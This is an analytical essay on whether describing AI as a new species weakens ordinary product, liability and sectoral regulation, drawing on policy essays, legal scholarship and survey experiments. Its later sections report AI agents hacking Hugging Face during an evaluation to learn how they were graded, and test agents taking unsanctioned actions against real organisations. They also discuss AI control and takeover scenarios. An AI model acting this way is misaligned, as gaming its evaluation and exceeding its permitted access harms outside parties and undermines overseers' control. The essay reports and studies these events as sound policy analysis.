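# Does calling AI a new species crowd out ordinary product and sectoral regulation?

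## What it means to call AI a species, and what ordinary regulation covers

The species framing describes artificial intelligence (AI) as a new kind of being, such as a species, an alien mind or a creature. Executives of companies that build AI systems use it, as do some outside writers. Critics argue that lawmakers who are preparing for a new form of life spend less effort on ordinary questions, such as who tested the product, who sold it and who pays when it injures someone. Defenders answer that the framing alerts people to dangers that product law does not cover, and that a government can write rules for those dangers as well as ordinary product rules. Much of the dispute is about words, but there is an underlying factual question of whether the way people describe AI has weakened the ordinary law on it.

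### Who uses the framing, and what they ask for

In a TED talk, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed that AI is best understood as "something like a new digital species" (Suleyman, 2024). He immediately added "don't take this too literally", and near the end he largely withdrew the claim, saying that AI distils everything people have made and in that sense "isn't a new species at all". He objected to calling AI a "tool", arguing that tools are wholly under human control, whereas AI systems remember, plan a little and can act by themselves if people let them. Microsoft AI's page for the talk, *What is AI anyway?*, calls the metaphor "unignorable" and says its purpose is to focus attention.

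Suleyman wanted policy to limit particular capabilities. He named autonomy and recursive self-improvement, meaning a model that rewrites its own code without a human in control, and he named the same two in an interview for Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*. He had offered the species metaphor himself, but when the head of TED asked about a species that could copy itself in nanoseconds, he conceded "one of the weaknesses of the species framing" and put the responsibility on engineers. He said self-replication would almost certainly not emerge by accident. It would come if engineers designed it in, and he thought they should not.

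The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares AI to an alien species. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he asked a London festival audience in September 2023 to imagine news that aliens would arrive in five years. He said they might be kind and might bring a cure for cancer, but would certainly take control of the world. People would be terrified, he said, and the only difference now was that the aliens were coming from California. He then asked for three practical measures: no freedom of speech for bots, a ban on AI passing itself off as human, and a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulators. That summer he had gone further on the second measure, calling for prison terms for executives who let bots pose as people, according to *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023).

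By January 2026 Harari had gone from comparing AI to aliens to comparing it to immigrants. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes his speech at Davos, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Switzerland. He told the leaders that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", and pressed them to decide whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits. He said AIs are obviously not persons in the everyday sense. Companies are already legal persons, but humans make their decisions, and he worried that an AI could run a company with no human behind it.

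Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, made the starkest statement of the three men. His October 2025 essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), which began as a conference speech, compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and accuses some people of spending heavily to persuade the public that it is only a tool. His argument does not require AI to be conscious. He says in a preamble that his fears and policy ideas would stay the same if a system were merely acting as if it were self-aware, because nobody can fully explain or predict it either way.

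He demanded disclosure, saying the public should force AI companies to share data on jobs, to monitor mental health and child safety on their platforms and share what they find, and to publish details about misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover" for more ambitious measures.

Much of this would fit in any consumer agency's work programme. Harari's rule against bots posing as people is a rule against deceiving customers, and Clark's second demand is about child safety on a commercial service. The speakers clearly did not offer the framing as a substitute for such rules. But neither Suleyman in his talk nor Clark in his essay mentions liability. Critics worry about this omission in particular, though it is weak evidence because a short speech leaves out a great deal. Calling AI a species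 may also affect listeners in ways that have little to do with what the speaker demands.

### Species talk, extinction warnings and everyday verbs

People debating this subject often conflate calling AI a species with warning of existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) and with using ordinary words that make software sound like a person. Some people do one of these without the others.

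The best-known warning of extinction from AI does not call AI a species. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as an essay in the magazine Noema recounts. Neither of those is a rival form of life in Harari's sense. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, is an even clearer case. In *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, a paper for the institute, Tsalidis (2026) argues that the most powerful AI systems should fall under the same product liability rules as cars, medicines and power tools. Suleyman, by contrast, used the species metaphor in a mostly cheerful talk and told his questioner that there was no evidence of anything near an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that many extinction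 scenarios assume.

Everyday words that describe AI as an agent are harder to interpret, because nearly everyone uses them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". The verb "says" presents ChatGPT as a speaker, so readers may expect of it what they expect of human speakers. Similarly, the word "rogue", common in 2026 for AI agents that broke into outside companies' computers, implies disobedience. But a reporter who writes "rogue agent" doesn't necessarily believe that AI is a new species. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people remain the source of its objectives and constraints. The term allows for autonomous action without implying that the system has a mind or moral responsibility.

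Some evidence may bear on the species framing, but only indirectly. An experiment in which people read about extinction tests the effect of extinction warnings. A court that rejects a company's claim that its chatbot acted alone is ruling on a legal defence, regardless of the metaphors the company's executives use.

### The ordinary law, and the newer kind

In April 2025, half a year before his creature essay, Clark contrasted AI with an everyday product (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He imagined Ford publishing a paper about the "car as an adversary" and explaining, when asked, that it cannot rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, which is "a long-term research challenge". The scene is absurd because readers know that such a paper would probably bring a call from the road-safety authority and, if anyone were harmed, a lawsuit. Ordinary regulation is the law behind that expectation,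 and it applies to AI as it does to other products and services.

Consumer protection law forbids sellers from deceiving customers or treating them unfairly. If a company advertises its chatbot as a qualified therapist, the consumer authority can act against the advertisement without deciding what kind of entity the chatbot is. Similarly, anti-discrimination law forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program screens them.

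Product liability makes the maker pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. If a car's driver-assistance software fails to detect a cyclist and the car hits them, the cyclist has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but may not have to prove what the engineers knew or intended.

A negligence claim depends on somebody having failed to take reasonable care, as when a developer releases a medical chatbot after its own tests have shown it recommending dangerous doses. Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the most general and flexible claim in the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States and Britain. Ramakrishnan also offers a qualified defence of using it against developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which chatbots and agents run. Advance regulation of those models is "anemic", in Ramakrishnan's word,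 so the courts will do most of the governing until that changes.

Sectoral regulation comes from the authority responsible for one field. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk medical devices before anyone may sell them. An article in Lawfare explains that regulation and product liability apply together to the same drug or device. The regulator uses aggregate data to set safety requirements before sale, while injured people enforce liability afterwards through individual lawsuits, and the prospect of those lawsuits gives producers a reason to take care. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out the normal-technology view, which holds that AI is a tool people can keep under control. They cite FDA supervision as a limit that already slows AI in medicine.

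Frontier-AI law is newer and much narrower. It covers only developers of the most capable models, and only catastrophic harm. Such a law typically requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the government. An injured customer usually cannot use it to claim compensation. Even a strict frontier-AI law can therefore do nothing for the cyclist or the patient.

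Not every law written for AI is a frontier-AI law, though. Existing law reached AI "incidentally", according to LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation), while the European Union's AI Act created a dedicated regime. That Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses and also has provisions on general-purpose models, so counting "AI laws" would be a poor way to tell whether ordinary regulation has been crowded out.

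### How a metaphor can steer the law

The species framing can weaken any of these tools only if it changes what officials do. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the same institute, traces how that might happen in LawAI's *AI is Like…*. The review collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "stochastic parrot" to "weapon" and "the new electricity", and notes what each one suggests to policymakers. Maas writes that metaphors can have an effect at five stages: when inventors and investors choose what to build, when scholars choose which impacts to study, when a problem competes for a place on the political agenda, when officials frame the options, and when legislators and judges decide which legal category applies.

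Some of Maas's examples concern the internet. For years the American military described "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict like land, sea or air. The metaphor supported the creation of a new military command and helped settle which agency took charge. Metaphors may also affect who is liable for what chatbots produce. An American statute known as Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of that protection, but if they liken it to an author of content, the maker is liable for its output. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work in The Regulatory Review, adds that treating chatbots as authors could put the viability of many AI products in doubt.

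The same reasoning applies to species and products. Maas associates "AI as a product" with business as usual, procurement procedures and product safety rules. He associates "alien" with inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception, which don't direct an official to an existing regulator as "product" does. "Legal entity" raises the possibility of rights and duties for the machine itself, the question Harari raised at Davos. "Animal" prompts discussion of who should answer for the behaviour of a creature with some autonomy. If critics are right about crowding out, it would begin with people thinking less readily of ordinary remedies.

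Such effects can be small. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned more towards law-and-order responses, and those who read "virus" gave more weight to measures in the style of public health, but a majority in both groups still preferred law and order. Vivid language does not always work equally well in campaigns either. Graphic descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, but the campaign against "killer robots" had less success. Maas also reports a finding by Krafft and colleagues that policymakers tend to define AI by human-like performance, whereas researchers more often define it by technical function. Krafft and colleagues suspect that the policymakers' habit steers them towards future threats, but did not measure this.

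Maas also sees limits in the product metaphor. Product safety rules may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model, and they fit poorly with violations of fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harm. Defenders of the species framing have a point here, because treating AI as a product leaves it to existing agencies, with the gaps in what they cover.

### Five channels and their tests

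Tobias Osborne, a professor who spoke to Business Insider, argues in *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says* that AI firms present themselves as guardians against the collapse of civilisation. He says governments then treat them "like national-security actors rather than product vendors", which weakens liability and discourages ordinary regulation. He is criticising doom talk in general, so his argument applies to the species framing only where the two overlap.

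Here, crowding out means that ordinary regulation is weaker, later or scarcer than it would have been without the species framing. Nobody can observe what regulation would have been in that case. Finding weak regulation in a country where people often talk about alien minds is not enough to establish crowding out. There must also be a mechanism by which the framing affects regulation, and five possible mechanisms emerge from the critics' arguments.

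Public attention is the simplest thing that could be crowded out. The Noema essay warned in 2023 that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and other pressing risks. But attention to superintelligence need not reduce attention to other AI risks. Someone frightened by Harari may also start reading about AI fraud, or may worry less about something unrelated to AI.

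Lawmakers' time is scarcer. A committee has limited hearing time and few drafting staff, so a bill on catastrophic AI risks can take up time that a consumer protection bill needed.

Calling AI a species could crowd out ordinary regulation by drawing money and specialists away from it. AlgorithmWatch, which criticises the focus on superintelligence, notes in a position paper that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sum is large, but it comes from a private funder and does not by itself show that a consumer agency or sector regulator lost funding.

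Blame is the channel closest to the species metaphor. If the AI is a being that acts, a company can try the autonomy defence, arguing that it is not liable because the AI acted on its own. The remaining channel is legislative bargains, in which Congress would adopt frontier-AI law and, in exchange, override the states' AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. A legislator who believes that catastrophe is the real problem may see giving up state consumer law as a small concession.

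| Channel | What would support crowding out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who read species or catastrophe messages become less concerned about present harms than people who do not | Their concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| Lawmakers' time | A consumer or liability bill stalls while the same legislature works on catastrophe, and the record links the two | The legislature passes both kinds of law, or the ordinary bill fails for another reason |
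| Budgets and expertise | Governments or funders move money or specialists from sector regulators and consumer work to frontier risks | The money for frontier risks is new, and ordinary regulators keep or increase theirs |
| Blame | A court or regulator lets a company off, wholly or partly, because the AI acted on its own | Courts treat the system as a product, or companies rely on defences that have nothing to do with autonomy |
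| Legislative bargains | A bill pairs frontier duties with preemption of consumer or liability law, and its sponsors use the special nature of AI to justify the trade | The bill preserves ordinary law, or its sponsors seek preemption with no frontier duties in return |

Some of these tests are much easier to run cleanly than others. Researchers can randomly assign readers to different messages, and judges write down their reasons, but nobody can rerun a parliamentary session without the talk of alien minds to see whether legislators would have acted differently.

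### Rival explanations

Companies had reasons to want weak regulation long before anyone called their products creatures, so every case should be checked against more familiar causes, most obviously lobbying. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* lists technologies whose makers have limited liability in the United States: Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, cell phone towers, and internet communications. Their makers got this protection without anyone describing the technologies as species.

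Competition between countries can also weaken regulation. Officials who fear that strict rules will hand the lead to China may hold back whether they think of AI as a new species or as ordinary software. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* argues for federal preemption on grounds of national competitiveness, and its case for less liability rests on treating AI as an ordinary component, like a motor. It reasons that a law holding motor makers responsible for guided bombs would also deprive people of blenders and dialysis machines, so lawmakers should regulate the application and not the motor.

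Late technical standards can delay regulation, and this may be the easiest cause of delay to overlook. Many safety laws depend on these standards, which spell out the tests a product must pass. If standards bodies finish them late, companies cannot tell what compliance requires, and a government may postpone the duties until they can. Judged by dates alone, such a delay looks the same as crowding out. Telling them apart takes evidence of why officials acted: the reasons they gave, who had asked for the change, and whether the standards were missing when the duties were due to begin.

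## The "normal technology" essay, the ethics critique and the replies

The most developed case against treating AI as a species is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect ruin both tend to picture a highly autonomous, perhaps superintelligent entity resembling a separate species. They think this picture is mistaken. They also think drastic measures based on it would do damage, which is a stronger charge than the common complaint that talk of doom is a distraction.

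### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict what AI will be like for the foreseeable future, and to prescribe that people treat it as a tool they can and should keep under control. A reader could accept the description and reject the prediction, believing that current chatbots are ordinary software but their successors won't be. Important technologies such as electricity and the internet also count as normal in this sense.

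Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the species picture starts with a popular diagram that ranks species by intelligence along a line. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence across species on one scale, and that we should worry instead about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare an AI system with people who have AI to help them. They expect the system to do far better than those people in relatively few real-world tasks, and not in forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to refute as worded. For example, an AI system that talks people into giving money to charity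 would not count against it, since people often give willingly.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence concentrate on alignment because they doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold the power, through measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security principle of "least privilege", under which a program gets access only to what it needs for its task.

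### Time to adapt

A laboratory can invent a better model very quickly, but companies then have to build applications with it (innovation), people and firms have to decide to use them (adoption), and use has to spread through the economy as organisations, habits and laws change (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Electric dynamos hardly affected productivity statistics for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole factories around the production line.

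The "normal technology" essay predicts that AI will spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made. Such errors are hard to catch in complex models, which is a good reason for hospitals and regulators to move slowly.

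If diffusion takes decades, ordinary regulators have time to do their work. The essay's best example is self-driving cars. State and federal authorities regulated the companies lightly but could always revoke a licence. Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' safety records caused that outcome. Some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars, but others will resemble social media, which they concede went differently. When a car hits someone, people can see which product failed, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to their users, and regulators have been slow to act.

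"AI as Normal Technology" points out that most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation that applies whether or not anyone uses AI, and that American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. It argues that people who call AI a "wild west" are looking only for rules aimed at models. The essay doesn't say that ordinary law has weakened, so it is hard to cite as evidence of crowding out.

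### Why drastic measures could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy argument is against nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences to build models, export controls on hardware, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such measures look sensible if AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands.

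If AI is normal, the same measures backfire. With fewer models on the market, a flaw in one would expose every application that relies on it, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. Only the employees of a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Defenders would lose a useful tool, since language models already help programmers find security holes, while a determined attacker can train his own. Power would also concentrate in a few hands, which would worsen the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest if AI is normal, including inequality, mass surveillance and the decay of democracy.

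This claim is different from the crowding-out claim. A government could keep every consumer law and still, by licensing only three developers, create companies that a consumer agency would struggle to discipline. The claim also doesn't depend on attention being scarce, because the licensing scheme would be just as damaging if the public worried equally about present and future harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead want resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. This includes early-warning systems, technical expertise in government, reporting of AI failures and legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help whatever AI turns out to be. A frontier-AI law typically requires disclosures close to what they recommend, so their argument counts much more against licences and bans than against such laws.

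The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" also depends on AI being normal, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Releasing models openly makes society more resilient if AI is normal, but could unleash a superintelligence if it is not, and they doubt that a compromise could satisfy both worries. They lean towards resilience partly because they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison is not wholly reassuring, because a prudent government would have begun to prepare if those measurements had been slow to arrive.

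*AI as Normal Technology* also makes an argument from legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Opponents say the situation is too urgent to observe that limit. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to wanting that too. That may well explain its popularity, but it doesn't show whether the essay is right.

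### The ethics critique, from 2023 to Osborne

An older criticism makes no forecast about diffusion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded within days. Their 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had described language models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that the letter steered the discussion towards imagined digital minds. They wrote that the harms of AI come from the acts of people and corporations, and listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They asked for laws that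 would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

That August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the point in Scientific American. They named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of tools already on the market, and urged policymakers to rely on research into such harms instead of AI companies' papers. Both texts contain recommendations about where attention should go, but no measurements of where it went.

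In January 2026 Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics in Hannover, complained that governments treat AI firms as security actors and not as vendors. A security actor can expect deference from regulators, secrecy and public subsidy, where a vendor would expect inspectors and lawsuits. Osborne told Business Insider that AI companies enjoy these advantages while other people bear the harm. The neglected harms he lists include psychological damage from chatbots and the copying of creative work without consent. His remedy is to apply existing product liability and duty-of-care laws.

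John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said something similar in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he argued that OpenAI explicitly says its technology is dangerous, and implies that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status".

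Both men make a plausible case about what companies would like, but Osborne gives Business Insider no example of governments obliging, such as an agency that dropped a case or a court that excused a firm because it saw the firm as a security actor. Some later evidence points the other way. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, fear that talk of rogue agents will weaken the investigations into the Hugging Face break-in, but the investigators they list include the officials who deal with vendors, namely the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer authority, and several state attorneys general.

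Regulators may also be weak for reasons unrelated to fears of AI doom. The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says the press's obsession with an AI apocalypse distracts from the fact that America's public-interest regulators "no longer function". If he is right, the panic draws attention away from the regulators' weakness, but something else may have caused it.

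### Taking the distraction argument apart

Most critics make the distraction argument in interviews or opinion pieces, which leaves its steps unclear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as two premises and a conclusion. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a side in the dispute, though readers can check the reasoning themselves.

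The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it brings more hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not yet exist. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from these premises, so a critic has to show that one of them is false. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

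| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can go to both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate policy debates | In part, alongside academics, politicians and civil society | Probably not; tobacco and energy executives had similar influence while playing risks down | It could, but firms in most industries push for self-regulation |
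| Companies steer discussion to the future | Limited evidence | Companies appear to use other tactics, such as restrictive staff agreements | To some extent, if they also play down present harm |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Evidence from 2024 suggests otherwise | The same evidence points the other way | In principle |

Causation is the weakest point in the argument. ChatGPT's success drew heavy investment into generative AI and also made more people worry about where the technology was going. Hype and fear would then rise together without either causing the other. Tobacco executives gained their influence over health policy by denying danger, so an industry can clearly influence policy without warning of catastrophe.

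Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about corporate framing. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and a complaint that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from warning regulators. But a company can apologise for a bad product, keep its staff quiet and still prefer to talk in public about the far future, and two examples are too few to show how often companies do this.

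Their evidence about politicians is now dated. They point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and to President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it no longer shows that Washington is addressing present harms. But the revocation doesn't support the distraction argument either, because Trump wanted fewer obstacles for AI companies and was not diverting effort to extinction risk.

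Swoboda and colleagues also question the premise that links these effects to distraction. They reply that attention and resources need not be zero-sum, and that a rule against present harm may also lower the chance of catastrophe. They cite suggestive evidence that interest in AI ethics held up as concern about extinction rose, though later experiments are more informative. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data is a sensible priority if one fears discrimination but may achieve little if one fears a takeover. So they allow that talk of existential risk could cause "some" distraction, and deny only that anyone has shown it to be significant.

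This answers the popular version of the argument fairly well. It doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who can accept that attention expands and still object to licensing. It only partly answers Osborne, whose claim is about how officials classify a company, not how much time they spend on it.

### What ordinary law may not supply

Defenders of the species framing can point to real gaps in ordinary law, including its timing. Liability usually comes after the injury. Sectoral regulators can act earlier, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that advance rules can fill this gap, because nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model. They rate liability more highly, but note that injured people may be unable to prove what caused their loss and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful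 development.

Another gap arises when a company can cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a court cannot collect more than the company has, so its expected liability is $200 million, a fifth of the harm. A $500 million safety measure that removed the risk entirely would save society twice what it cost. But a company that looks only at its own liability would decline, because it would be spending $500 million to save $200 million.

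The gap closes for a company worth more than the damage it might do, and compulsory insurance can narrow it for other companies, up to the limit of what insurers will cover. Neither wealth nor insurance helps with human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this difficulty when they concede that a careless company might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort. Their answer is to prevent such concentration.

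Developers also run systems that they never sell. Product liability generally requires that somebody has supplied a product, and consumer law requires a consumer. According to Hindustan Times, the break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test that included an unreleased model, so no customer had bought or used the system. Negligence law covers more, because an outsider can sue over careless testing as well as over a bad product. But the outsider has to find out what happened inside the developer's laboratory, and a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents would help with that.

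These gaps have little to do with whether AI is alive or alien. Owners of chemical plants and nuclear reactors can also cause losses larger than they can pay for, and legislators dealt with that risk without describing reactors as living things.

### Two ways to change private law

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way for ordinary liability law to address harms that exceed a company's assets. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adapting punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation but normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them without proof of malice or recklessness where an AI system has caused modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. The company would then pay, in the smaller case, for having risked a catastrophe it could never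 have paid for afterwards. He would also have courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that those responsible are liable for harm even if they were not careless.

The earlier figures show how this might work. The company escapes $0.8 billion of expected liability. Suppose the same weakness in its systems also creates a 10% chance of a small accident costing $50 million. If a court adds $8 billion in punitive damages after the small accident, the expected penalty is 10% of $8 billion, which equals the $0.8 billion the company escapes. The company can afford $8 billion, so the threat is credible, and the $500 million safety measure now looks worth buying.

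The method works only if small accidents are much more common than large ones. If the chance of the small accident were 1%, the award would have to be $80 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay. With these numbers, the method stops working once the chance drops below about 4%. A dangerous system that causes no small accidents first would escape it altogether. The method also faces a constitutional obstacle, because the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed compensation by more than a single-digit multiple, and $8 billion is 160 times $50 million.

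Weil proposes using tort law, which injured customers already use, because he fears catastrophe. At least among scholars, worry about extinction can lead to proposals for stronger ordinary liability. The same worry led the Future of Life Institute to publish a paper in favour of treating AI as a product.

By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that legislators should give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when wronged, which companies already have. Their reason is human safety, not the welfare of machines. They imagine AI systems that can pursue long-term plans and have goals that people don't share, and they model the relationship between these systems and people as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if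 neither had.

Trade could change that calculation. Suppose an attack would gain an AI system 10 units once, while honest dealing with people would bring it 2 units a year. If the system expects those dealings to last more than five years, it does better by not attacking. But it can expect that only if people have to honour their contracts with it and can't take its earnings, which is why Salib and Goldstein want the rights to be enforceable in court. They think protection from cruelty alone, of the kind many countries give animals, would do little because it would give the system nothing to trade for.

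The proposal takes the species framing more literally than Suleyman or Clark does, and it depends on demanding conditions. The AI systems must have stable aims, people must still have something to offer them, and neither side can be strong enough to win easily. The proposal could also shift blame. Once an AI system can own property and appear in court, its developer can blame the system, and the victim may end up suing a defendant that can't pay. Legislators could prevent that by keeping the developer liable as well. Weil's scheme avoids the problem because the company remains the only defendant.

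### The essay after the summer of 2026

Events in 2026 have given the normal-technology view mixed support, but it has held up reasonably well on diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Firms have continued to adopt AI gradually, even as the models improved very fast. The essay led readers to expect this gap between invention and use.

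The normal-technology view looks weaker on control. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor held that the risks of AI come much more from deployment than from development. They also argued that a system that takes its orders too literally would be found out in low-stakes settings, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The July incident fits this argument badly. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which they published in their newsletter in September 2026, recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. The literal-mindedness did show up in a test, but the test itself harmed an outside company before any deployment.

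Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar trouble, according to a report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Entries Tagged "AI"*. The institute set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions, so it is unclear how much of the trouble comes from advanced agents in general and how much from the way Anthropic built this model.

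Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position somewhat in response. They still think that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, the same kind of criticism one would make of a badly run factory. But they also concede in AI as Normal Technology that controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that keeping control of more capable agents will require enough investment in research, in usable tools and in getting companies to adopt them. In 2025 they had expected market forces to drive most of this effort, because they thought poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying.

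They now want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, as any manufacturer would expect to be. They also want standards for how AI developers run their organisations, to slow companies that are used to moving fast and breaking things.

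## Studies of attention: do warnings of catastrophe displace concern about present harm?

The philosophical version of the distraction argument is hard to settle by reasoning, but researchers can test part of it by showing people warnings of catastrophe and measuring whether they then care less about the harm AI does today. Experiments on the public have done this fairly well, but there is much less evidence on lawmakers. Experiments on blame come closest to the species framing, because some of them vary whether a text describes AI as an agent or as a tool.

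### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential threats from AI. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

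Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Participants in the February experiment rated only capability, those in May rated likelihood and impact, and those in June rated all three.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

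| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February, US | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June, US | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June, US | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May, US and Britain | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
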